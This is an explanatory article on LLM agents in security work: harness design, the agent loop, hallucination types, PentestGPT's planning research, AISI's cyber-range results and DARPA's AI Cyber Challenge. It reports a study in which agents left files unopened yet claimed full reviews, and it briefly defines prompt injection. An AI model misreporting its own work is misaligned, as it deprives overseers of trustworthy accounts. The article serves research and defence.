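# LLM agents in cybersecurity: how they plan, run commands and read results, and how they fail

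## How a language model becomes an agent for security work

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its training material includes a lot of code and security writing, so it can often explain a vulnerability or suggest a sensible command, but it cannot run the command itself. An LLM agent is an LLM that ordinary software connects to tools. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model proposes the next step. Researchers and companies have tried such agents on most of the jobs that security specialists do, three of which are introduced below.

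Penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break into a system and find its weaknesses before an attacker does. The person in charge sets the scope, which is the systems the tester may target and the actions the tester may take. Much of the research uses capture-the-flag challenges instead of live systems. In these challenges, the tester proves success by retrieving a secret text, the flag, from a practice system.

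Finding and patching bugs starts from a program's code. A bug report should include a reproducer, an input or test that triggers the bug, so that others can confirm it. The patch then needs a separate check. *SoK* (Khurana and Jain, 2025), a survey of 21 works on security agents, defines this check as evidence that the patch stops the vulnerability and its close variants without breaking anything else.

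Alert investigation is defensive work. When monitoring software flags something unusual, such as a login at a strange hour, an analyst searches the logs to work out whether an attack took place, how it began and what it reached. Many alerts turn out to be harmless, so much of the skill is in judging which ones to close.

### What the harness adds

A language model on its own will probably produce an answer when asked whether a company's web server is out of date. But it has no access to the server, so the answer can only come from the question and the training text. Software called a harness provides that access. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model together with its harness, which assembles the model's input, runs the tools, tracks the state of the task, and determines when to check the work or recover from an error.

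In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) built agents for 30 web-based capture-the-flag challenges. Each agent starts from a prompt, the text given to the model, which sets out the task and describes two tools, one for running terminal commands and one for running short Python programs. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that contains the tool's name, the command and, in this design, a reason for the command. The harness runs the command and adds the output to a scratchpad of notes, which goes back to the model at the next step. The run stops when the model outputs the flag or gives up, or after 50 steps.

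The model can affect the target only through the harness, which acts on the text the model writes. The harness can therefore log every command, refuse some, or hold a risky one until a person approves it.

The scratchpad can outgrow the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at one step, because security tools print so much. Bouchari and colleagues had the agent summarise its earlier findings when the notes grew too long. That helps, but Wang, Wen and colleagues warn that a summary can also change the facts, for example by turning "not checked" into "verified". The agents still failed some challenges because every attempt depended on the previous reply, and the growing material crowded out the rest of the window.

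Harnesses also cause errors. When Wang, Wen and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system on general research questions, they found that a model provider's content filter had crashed 26 of them. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, so anyone who read only the answers would have blamed the model.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, machines and networks a program can reach. In a file-review experiment for *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran each agent inside a container, a sealed-off software environment, and let it contact only a short list of internet addresses that the agent software needed. Such a limit on outgoing connections, enforced outside the model, is called an egress control. Bouchari and colleagues also told their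 agents not to browse the host machine's files, but a prompt instruction works only as long as the model follows it.

### The loop and its origin

The whole arrangement fits in a few symbols. Write g for the goal and hₜ for the history before step t, that is, every earlier action and what came back:

hₜ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

At step t, the model picks an action aₜ based on g and the history hₜ. The environment (the terminal, the network, the files) returns an observation oₜ, such as command output or an error message. Adding aₜ and oₜ to the end of hₜ gives hₜ₊₁, and the loop repeats.

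Two things follow. The model has no memory of the run apart from the history, or whatever part of it still fits in the context window. And the history holds the model's own words next to the tool output, with nothing in the loop itself to mark one as more reliable than the other. (Text that an outsider wrote also arrives as an observation, which is the opening for prompt injection: text in material the agent reads that is written to make it follow someone else's instructions.)

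The scheme comes, with slightly different numbering, from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Earlier work had mostly treated reasoning and acting separately. *ReAct* counts a thought as one more kind of action. A thought changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, but it is added to the history. The model can therefore write down a plan, track progress or note that a search failed, and use what it wrote in later steps.

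The ReAct paper tested its method on questions that need several Wikipedia passages to answer, giving the model a tool that could search for a page, look up a phrase in it, and finish with an answer. Its authors then read 200 runs by hand, half from ReAct and half from a method in which the model only reasoned, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Invented facts or reasoning explained 56% of the reasoning-only failures and none of ReAct's. ReAct was still less accurate on this test, answering 27.4% of the questions correctly against 29.4% for the reasoning-only method. In 23% of ReAct's failures the search returned nothing useful, and in 47% the model reasoned badly, often by repeating the same thought and action. The model, PaLM-540B, is very old by now, but the tradeoff is still recognisable, since tools give a model facts to work from but also new ways to get stuck.

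### Planner, executor, perceptor

Security researchers usually divide the loop into three jobs, which *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls planner, executor and perceptor. The planner works out which actions are currently possible and which to prioritize. The executor turns that choice into a command and runs it. The perceptor converts the raw output into a form the planner can use. Among the frameworks that *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) tabulates, the component that does the perceptor's job is called a "summarizer", a "recorder" or an "information aggregator".

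One model can do all three jobs, or each can go to a separate model, conventional software or a person. In the original PentestGPT, the model planned with a tree of tasks and a human typed the commands. If the planner is just a language model reading the history, the agent may have no separate perceptor.

Dividing the work among separate roles helps somewhat. Bouchari and colleagues compared a lone executor with a version that added a planner and an evaluator, a second model that scores each proposed action before it runs. With GPT-5, both versions solved 19 of the 30 challenges at least once in three tries, but the fuller version was more consistent. It solved 16 challenges in all three tries, against 12 for the lone executor, and took 24 steps on average, against 32. Changing the model made a larger difference, since the lone executor solved only 9 challenges with the older GPT-4.1. Wang,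 Shi and colleagues likewise found that Claude Code, a general coding agent, beat every earlier specialised system in their comparison. Their own system, CheckMate, beat Claude Code by more than 20%, using a conventional planning algorithm that tracks what each action requires and what it changes.

Separating planning from execution also helps diagnose failures. Bouchari and colleagues' planner identified the right weakness in 23 of the 30 challenges, and execution failed in only 4 of those. More failures therefore came from missing the weakness than from failing to exploit it.

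### A version check in four turns

A harmless job shows the loop at work. A public advisory says that a certain file-parsing library has a flaw, and a team wants to know whether its own project uses an affected version. (The version numbers here are made up.)

1. The model asks for the advisory. The harness returns the text: every version before 2.4.1 has the flaw.
2. The model asks for the file in which the project lists its libraries. The library is there, but the file gives no version number.
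3. The model asks the package manager, the program that installs libraries, which version the project has. The output is 2.3.0.
4. The model compares 2.3.0 with 2.4.1 and reports that the project is affected, naming the advisory and the package manager's output as its evidence. The harness recognises a final answer and stops.

In a second run, the model makes one mistake. Turns 1 and 2 go as before, and the project's file still gives no version. At turn 3, the model writes in its notes that the project uses version 2.6.0 of the library, a plausible number for a version that was never released. It then asks for the library's release notes to see whether 2.6.0 includes the repair. The notes show that the repair arrived in 2.4.1, and they list no version after 2.5.2. At turn 4, the model compares 2.6.0 with 2.4.1 and reports that the project is safe.

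Every tool worked, and the comparison in turn 4 was correct except that it relied on a false version number, "2.6.0". By then the number was in the history, where it looked the same as a fact read from a file. The release notes contained evidence against it, because they showed no such version, but nothing in the loop forced the model to go back and check.

Models do make this kind of mistake with versions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, cite an industry analysis of 36,870 upgrade recommendations made with the help of language models, in which about 28% of the suggested versions were hallucinated. In their own tests of ten models on 1,000 programming tasks, telling the model to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but supplying the permitted versions from outside substantially reduced the number of vulnerable ones. These results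 support looking up the version number, as the agent does in turn 3 of the correct run.

### Three kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is a statement the model makes that its evidence does not support. For agents, it is useful to distinguish three kinds, because different checks detect them.

An invented fact, such as version 2.6.0, has no source in the history. In a misread output, the model gets a real source wrong. For example, the package manager prints 2.3.0 and the model uses 3.2.0, or the model takes a "connection refused" message as proof that a machine doesn't exist. A false report of success misstates the agent's own work, as when the agent claims in its final answer that it checked all twelve projects but the log shows that it opened only seven. Some papers divide these errors more finely. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for office software tasks, separates claims of an action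 that the log doesn't contain from claims that the whole task is complete, and *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) sorts agent hallucinations into five types by the part of the agent involved.

Wang, Wen and colleagues traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on general questions rather than security work, back to the first fault that led to the failure. An invented fact, result or placeholder was the first fault in 26% of the runs, and a misread or dropped observation in 11%. The largest group, 42%, began with a poor decision made on adequate information. These shares are rough because a language model labelled the faults, with no human check on agreement.

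In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. The study's most direct remedy for invented facts is a rule that no claim enters the notes without a source. This rule would have stopped "2.6.0" at turn 3, although nobody reran the tasks to test it.

Misreadings are harder to catch because a wrong value can look normal. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in the tools of six models, most of them older or smaller. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a wrong value in the right format in only 58.8%. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong. Prompts that told the agents to verify what their tools returned brought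 no improvement. Agents respond much more reliably to error messages than to content that doesn't make sense. This lesson applies to misreadings too, although in these trials the agents read the output correctly and the output itself was false.

Smyth and colleagues found false reports of success in stronger models. They gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, five jobs that required reading every file in a folder, one of them a security audit of a billing service. All the files fitted in the context window, but the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final report or did not mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of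 agents that had opened everything. The remedy is simple in principle, because the harness already logs every file the agent opens.

### How errors add up

Why does a small slip matter so much? The usual answer is a short calculation. Suppose that a task takes N steps, that each step comes out right with probability p, and that one wrong step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is pᴺ. With steps that are 98% reliable and a task of 50 steps:

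0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

An agent with a 98% chance of getting each step right has about a 36% chance of finishing a 50-step task and a 13% chance of finishing a 100-step task. To have a 90% chance of finishing the 50-step task, it would need to be about 99.8% reliable at each step.

Real agents can do better or worse than this. They can do better by repairing errors. A mistyped command, for example, produces an error message, and the model reads it and tries again without harming the task. If the agent caught and fixed half of its errors straight away, only 1% of steps would do lasting damage, and the chance of finishing 50 steps would rise to roughly 60%. Wang, Wen and colleagues give a fuller model, with invented numbers, in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being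 lost. If the agent never recovers, about one run in ten is not yet lost after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of recovering at each contaminated step, the figure is about six in ten, even though the rate of new errors is the same.

But the model bases every later choice on the history, so a wrong entry makes further wrong entries more likely, as happened with version 2.6.0. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this by filling a model's history with wrong answers, and accuracy on later turns fell, even in larger models. It did not fall in the versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering, which suggests that this particular weakness may be fading.

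Agents also tend to make errors early in a run that become visible only much later. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents using models from 2025. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7 and could no longer recover by about step 12, but showed no outward sign of trouble until about step 16. A person who waits for visible trouble before stepping in would usually be too late.

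Researchers don't yet know whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the risk stays constant, so that each agent has a half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the risk falls. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the usual data, success rates plotted against task length, can't show this. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and pooling them flattens the curve as though the risk were falling, even when it is constant within each task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much the tasks differ. In one public dataset from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, they suggest that the risk rises for all five frontier models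 examined. That result depends on assumptions the data can't verify, and in a second dataset the result changes with how the evaluators obtained the human completion times. Zhao suggests settling the question by giving agents the same task at several lengths.

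## PentestGPT from 2023 to 2026: planning a long test

A penetration test is long, and a finding from the first hour may not be useful until the fifth. An agent has to keep track of many findings and repeatedly choose what to try next. PentestGPT, an open-source system from 2023, is useful for studying both problems because it has gone through several designs and researchers have examined its failures closely.

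### The original task tree

In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) first tested chatbots without any special software. They divided the work of hacking 13 practice machines, taken from two training platforms, into 182 subtasks. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard chose the actions. Certified penetration testers carried out what the model suggested, including obvious mistakes, and gave it the results. GPT-4 did best, completing 95 subtasks and 5 whole machines.

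The researchers then counted the causes of failure across 195 trials. The most common was lost context (74 cases), in which the model stopped taking account of something it had found earlier. False commands came next (55), some of them for tools that don't exist. The other causes were deadlocks (45), misread scan results (40), misread source code (37) and failure to write a working exploit (34). The counts total 285, so some trials had more than one cause. The models also tended to pursue whatever they had found last until they ran out of ideas, whereas experienced testers weigh several routes.

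PentestGPT was the researchers' answer to these failures. It divides the work among three sessions of the same model, each with its own conversation. The reasoning session keeps the plan in a task tree, a nested list of jobs with the status of each. Partway through a test, the tree might look like this:

- Scan for open services (completed)
- Test each service
  - File transfer (completed)
  - Remote login (failed)
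  - Website (ongoing)
    - Look for unlisted pages (to do)

The reasoning session updates the tree after each result, and a check tests whether only the entries at the ends of branches have changed. One command's result should not change the whole plan, so a larger change suggests that the model has made something up, and it has to redo the update. The reasoning session then picks the most promising open task. A generation session, which starts afresh for each task, works out the detailed steps and writes the commands. A parsing session shortens the output of security tools. A human ran the commands and could also correct the tree.

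With GPT-4, PentestGPT solved six of the seven easy machines and two of the four medium ones, while GPT-4 alone solved four easy machines and one medium one. The tree mattered most, since without the reasoning session that maintains it, the system completed only about half as many subtasks as the full version, and fewer than GPT-4 alone. Removing the parsing session made little difference. On one machine, the tester has to combine what two services reveal. GPT-4 alone focused on one service and never connected it with the other, but PentestGPT moved between them and found the connection.

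### Capability gaps and planning failures

By early 2026 there were dozens of such systems. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 28 of them and ran five, including the original PentestGPT, on three benchmarks. XBOW has 104 web tasks that typically take one to three steps. The PentestGPT benchmark is the set of 13 machines from 2023. GOAD is a practice Windows network of five computers, where a successful attack takes five to ten steps.

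Better models had already narrowed the gap between the designs. The five systems completed 27% to 39% of the XBOW tasks with GPT-4o and 40% to 49% with GPT-5. Many of the systems' features, such as PentestGPT's compression of tool output, had made up for weaknesses that newer models no longer had.

Two researchers read the logs of 200 failed runs, 40 from each system, to find out what still went wrong. They called a failure a capability gap if the agent had the right idea but couldn't carry it out, for instance because it got a tool's syntax wrong. They called it a planning failure if the agent had shown earlier in the run that it had the tools and knowledge it needed, but still failed. Capability gaps accounted for 42% of the failures and planning failures for 58%.

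| Group | Failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Missing tool or incorrect syntax | 26% |
| Capability gap | Misparsed output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Planning failure | Context forgetting: the agent loses something it found earlier, such as a password | 18% |
| Planning failure | Premature commitment: it pursues one route before looking for easier ones | 16% |
| Planning failure | Exploration imbalance: it goes on gathering information and never acts on it | 12% |
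| Planning failure | Chain failure: it completes separate stages but can't join them into one attack | 12% |

The mix of failure types depends heavily on the length of the task. Capability gaps made up 68% of failures on XBOW's short tasks, while planning failures made up 79% on GOAD's longer ones. A good score on short tasks is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will do on long ones, where failures usually have a different cause.

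The researchers partly tested this division by giving the original PentestGPT the tool documentation it lacked. Its score on XBOW rose from 27% to 38%, which supports the idea that better engineering can close capability gaps. The planning category has weaker support because it rests on the judgment of two readers whose team later proposed a remedy for it.

### How version 2 estimates difficulty

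The team traced the planning failures to one missing ability: the agents couldn't tell whether a route needed 3 more steps or 30. An agent without that estimate may work on a hopeless route until its context window is full. PentestGPT version 2 therefore gives each branch of its tree a difficulty score, D, and updates it during the run:

D = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

All four inputs lie between 0 and 1. H is the model's estimate of the number of steps left on a branch, compared with the other open branches. H uses a comparison because, in a pilot study, the model's step estimates were off by about four steps on average, but it ranked branches from short to long fairly well. E is the strength of the evidence, which is low for a guess and 1 for access that the agent has confirmed. C is the share of the context window already in use, and S is the success rate so far on that branch.

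Two branches with made-up values show how the score works when 30% of the context window is in use. The first looks long (H = 0.9), rests on a guess (E = 0.3) and has mostly failed so far (S = 0.2), so it scores 0.27 + 0.21 + 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.70. The second looks short (H = 0.1), has good evidence (E = 0.8) and has mostly gone well (S = 0.7), so it scores 0.03 + 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.21. Version 2 gathers more information before committing to a branch that scores above 0.6, and goes ahead with one that scores below 0.3. In between, the model decides. If a branch still scores above 0.8 after three attempts, the software drops it, although new login details found elsewhere can bring it back.

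Version 2 has two other main parts. A tool layer gives the model structured interfaces to 38 security tools, with checks on what it enters. A memory component stores findings in a database outside the context window and supplies the ones relevant to the current branch. The researchers added the parts one at a time, using GPT-5.2:

| System | XBOW tasks completed | Machines solved (of 13) | GOAD computers taken over (of 5) |
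|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent with GPT-5.2 | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| + tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| + difficulty-based planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| + memory (full version 2) | 85% | 12 | 4 |
| Best version 2 result with any model | 91% | 12 | 4 |
| Best earlier system with any model | 61% | 9 | 2 |

Better tools raised the XBOW score most and had no effect on the GOAD score, as one would expect if long attacks fail for reasons other than poor tooling. Earlier systems kept their own tool interfaces in the comparison, so part of version 2's lead over them comes from better tooling.

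Version 2 also switched routes sooner, after about 5 steps on the 13 machines, compared with 12 for the original. On one hard machine, the original made 47 failed attempts to crack a password and never looked for an alternative. Version 2 gave up on cracking and found another way to log in.

According to the study's introduction, adding difficulty estimates cut the rate of planning failures from 58% to 27%, while the rate of capability gaps stayed the same. This is the most direct evidence for the team's diagnosis, but the paper gives no table or breakdown. The two rates can't both be shares of all failures, because one would rise as the other fell. Perhaps the researchers meant that for every 100 original failures, the 42 capability gaps remained and the planning failures fell from 58 to 27. The gains on GOAD are easier to interpret.

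A difficulty score can also make the agent abandon the right route, because a route that needs a new idea gets the same high score as one that leads nowhere. PlayerTwo, the one machine that version 2 never solved, uses a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. The agent identified the relevant service and tried it three times without success. The model couldn't estimate how many steps remained, and the software dropped the branch.

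### Old and new harnesses at the University of Virginia

The PentestGPT project has since documented another design, which runs without a human and is organised quite differently from version 2. Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) compared it with the original in *Big Enough to Break Out*. They ran the original harness with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and the new harness with Claude Opus 4.8. In the original setup, a person still typed the commands but made no decisions.

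In the new harness, a supervisor model picks one task and an executor model carries it out. Both start each turn in a fresh session, without the earlier conversation history. Ordinary software runs the loop and keeps the official record in a database. The software accepts an observation only if its text is an exact, continuous excerpt from real command or tool output. The models' own summaries stay in the logs for diagnosis but don't count as evidence.

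This is a strict form of the rule, mentioned earlier, that no claim enters the notes without a source. It blocks both miscopied and invented values, but it can't guarantee that the model understands what it copies. It also doesn't help if the output is false, as it might be on a decoy server set up by defenders. Every run of the new harness used the rule, so the study doesn't measure how many errors it prevents.

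The targets were three public practice machines called Metasploitable 2, Bob and Tr0ll. The old harness with Kimi and the new harness with Claude both solved Metasploitable 2 every time. On the other two machines, the old harness with Kimi failed all three of its runs, although it completed 7 to 9 of the 14 subtasks each time. The new harness with Claude solved both machines in every run.

That gap is large, but its cause is unclear because the model, the harness, the memory system and the role of the human all changed at once. Separating these causes would have required running the same model in both harnesses, or both models in the same one. The samples were also small, with only one old-harness run on Bob, and all three machines have public solutions that the models may have seen in training. The result doesn't measure open-weight models in general, because Kimi ran only in the weaker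 harness. The Decoder reports that open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on a simulated network.

To score Bob and Tr0ll, the team gave credit for a subtask only when the log contained direct evidence, such as command output. The agent's own claim of success was not enough. The team also sorted failures into six types, adapted from the 2023 list:

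- Context loss: the agent behaves as if it no longer knows an earlier result.
- False command generation: it writes a command that is invalid or can't run.
- False output interpretation: it draws a conclusion that the output doesn't support.
- Failure to identify the solution path: it has the relevant findings but doesn't connect them into a next step.
- Hallucinated finding: it states something without support and then reasons from it.
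- Fixation: it keeps varying a tactic that has failed without changing its broader approach.

Fixation appeared in all three failed runs on Bob and Tr0ll. In one, the agent found a password but didn't recognise it, then spent about ten rounds guessing other passwords.

### Lost memory or poor planning?

One common explanation for why agents stall in long tests is that they lose earlier findings, so they repeat work and miss connections. Another is that they have the findings but choose badly which ones to pursue. The first explanation calls for more memory, and the second calls for better ways to decide when to commit to a route and when to abandon it.

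Lost context was the leading cause of failure in the 2023 counts, which suggests that memory was the main problem. But models then had small context windows, and GPT-4 often worked with only 8,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Longer windows don't remove the problem entirely. In a controlled test for the 2026 study by Deng and colleagues, the accuracy of three older models fell from 94% when the window was 40% full to 61% when it was 80% full. Forgetting was also the largest category of planning failure in the study's 200 logs, and adding memory to version 2 improved its results on all three benchmarks. The memory component also keeps irrelevant text out of the prompt, so the improvement may have come partly from a less crowded window.

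Lovelace and colleagues tested the memory explanation by giving both harnesses a set of notes on what the agent had already examined. In the new harness, software copied each observation into the notes, and the supervisor could read them before choosing a task. The notes couldn't improve the new harness's outcomes, because it solved all three machines without them. It also never repeated a search with the same objective, so it had no forgetting for the notes to correct. On Tr0ll, the supervisor needed an average of 6.3 decisions with the notes and 9.0 without them, but with three runs per condition, the difference could easily be chance.

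In the old harness, the researchers tried the notes only on Metasploitable 2, which Kimi already solved every time. The number of rounds stayed the same, but reasoning time per round nearly tripled, from 99 to 287 seconds, because the model made an extra call each time to update the notes. During development of the new harness, the executor could also read the notes, and in one run it spent so many turns reading them that it ended one step short of full control. The researchers then limited the notes to the supervisor.

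These tests show that extra memory doesn't help on tasks short enough for the agent to remember everything, but not whether it would help on longer ones. The study's stronger evidence for poor planning is that in all three failed runs with the old harness, the agent didn't act on findings that pointed to a way forward. In one of those runs the agent also lost context repeatedly, but it finally stalled because it mistook a web path for a memory address.

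The researchers also made three exploratory runs on Enigma, a longer target, using the new harness with Claude Opus 5 and no extra notes. All three used up their 60 decisions without getting into the machine. The supervisor kept dividing the same two services into smaller questions, with 24 to 26 tasks for listing what was there and 27 to 32 for testing it, though it never repeated a search with the same objective. Two of the runs ended with no exploitation task on record. The database kept every finding, but the supervisor received only a selection at each step.

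Poor planning therefore seems to better explain why agents fail when their harness already stores their findings reliably. But the evidence is thin, with three failures from the weaker setup and three exploratory runs. The explanations also overlap, because an agent that works too long on a bad route fills its context window and then starts to forget. The researchers suggest running Enigma again with the notes switched on, but they haven't done it.

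### What the newest models can do

In a February 2026 study, Deng and colleagues named three barriers that better tools or prompts would not remove: attacks that need a new idea, defenders who actively deceive the agent, and campaigns that last for weeks. They concluded that fully autonomous penetration testing was still distant. Ten months later, that view is out of date, at least on the first barrier.

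The evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced AI models. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended company network. It said it could not "say for sure" whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*). AISI then built harder networks. The hardest is a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, gives the results for that network.

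GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the network and expected it to last much longer as a test. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

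How the models worked matters even more for the February study's conclusions. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents received only a goal, administrative control of the company's research systems. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier networks. Version 2 failed to do something similar on PlayerTwo, where no documented method existed and the agent gave up after three attempts.

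The result also weakens the February study's claim that larger or better models alone won't remove planning failures. The Astra models sustained a plan for many hours on a network where their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. This isn't a clean test of the claim, however, because Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, as AISI noted according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

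OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical", its highest level, if the model can do either of two things. The first is to find and develop, without human help, working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI said its results support that rating for both Astra models, and the results are most relevant to the second condition.

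Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-defended company. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login details. One set of Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do with the models. But AISI calls the result a lower bound on what the models can do, since a bigger budget, a better harness or human guidance could improve it.

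The February study's second barrier, active defenders, remains largely untested, because Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders and responding. The models may have improved less here. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier outside evaluation, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not compromise fully hardened targets, so results against such targets probably depend a good deal on what each evaluator means by "hardened". As for campaigns that last for weeks, even GPT-6 Astra's median run took less than two days.

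## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: checking bugs and patches by running code

DARPA, a US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to August 2025 as a contest for automated systems that find and repair bugs in open-source software. The contest is useful for studying hallucination because its rules relied on running the code. To earn points for a bug, a system had to supply a reproducer that made the program fail, not just a convincing description.

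*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), written by several finalists and the organisers, gives the fullest account of the competition. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, which lasted about 143 hours. The organisers had planted 63 bugs in 24 real projects, 40 of them in C code and 23 in Java. They wrote most of the bugs by hand so that they wouldn't be in the models' training data. Each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, explains that the rules banned human interaction. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report, the systems had no internet access beyond approved models and the resources they needed to run.

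### Fuzzing, sanitizers and regression tests

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. A fuzzer usually starts with a few valid inputs and changes them at random. When a changed input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further.

Many bugs don't cause an obvious failure. A program might read past the end of a block of memory and carry on with whatever was stored there. A sanitizer adds checks to the program when it is compiled. If a check detects an error, it stops the program and prints what went wrong and where. Each sanitizer covers only certain kinds of error. One planted bug was an arithmetic error that the usual memory sanitizer doesn't detect, and only Trail of Bits' system handled it correctly.

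Developers keep regression tests alongside a project to check that its existing features still work after a change. These tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test.

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers, which use no language model, on the planted bugs. The fuzzers found 30 of the 40 bugs in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often need a complicated structure. Six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 bugs that these fuzzers missed. The researchers credit most of that advantage to language models, which can read the code that checks an input and then write an input that passes.

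### Rules and scoring

Some challenges covered a whole project, and others covered only a recent change to its code. A system could submit four things:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| A reproducer | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that stops the bug and keeps the program's features | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on a warning from a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle that links the submissions about one bug | −7 to 7 |

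The organisers tested each patch against every team's reproducers, so blocking one known input wasn't enough. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winners' patching system, says they also checked the patches by hand after the contest. Three teams submitted some patches for suspected bugs without a reproducer of their own.

The points for a submission fell over time, to half at the last minute. Inaccurate submissions reduced a team's total for the challenge, by 6% if half of its submissions were accurate and by 13% if only 40% were. These figures match a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of accurate submissions, so the penalty is tiny for a few mistakes but grows steeply as their share rises. Theori, which came third, lost 16.3 points to this penalty and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits.

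### What the systems found

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted bugs (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% and patched 25%. The seven systems also found 18 real bugs that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real bugs, of which the systems had patched 12.

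DARPA reports an average cost of about $152 per task, and its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts every successful reproducer, patch, verdict or bundle as a task, so this is not the cost of finding and fixing a bug. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. That total is about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched bugs, although several teams often paid to patch the same one.

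Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that gap to reliability. The second- and third-place systems largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space.

### From source code to accepted patch

Trail of Bits described its system, Buttercup, in *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025), and in a conference talk, *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025). The work went roughly as follows:

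| Step | Done by |
|---|---|
| 1. Compile the program with and without sanitizers | Ordinary programs |
| 2. Build a searchable index of the code | Ordinary programs |
| 3. Write starting inputs for the fuzzer | Language model |
| 4. Run the fuzzer | Ordinary programs |
| 5. Read the code for likely bugs and write inputs to trigger them | Language model |
| 6. Run the inputs and keep those that cause a crash, a timeout or a sanitizer report | Ordinary programs |
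| 7. Group reproducers that seem to come from the same bug | Ordinary programs |
| 8. Work out the cause and write a patch | Language model |
| 9. Compile the patched program, rerun the reproducers and run the project's tests | Ordinary programs |
| 10. If a check fails, decide what to change and try again | Language model |
| 11. Submit a patch that passes | Ordinary programs |

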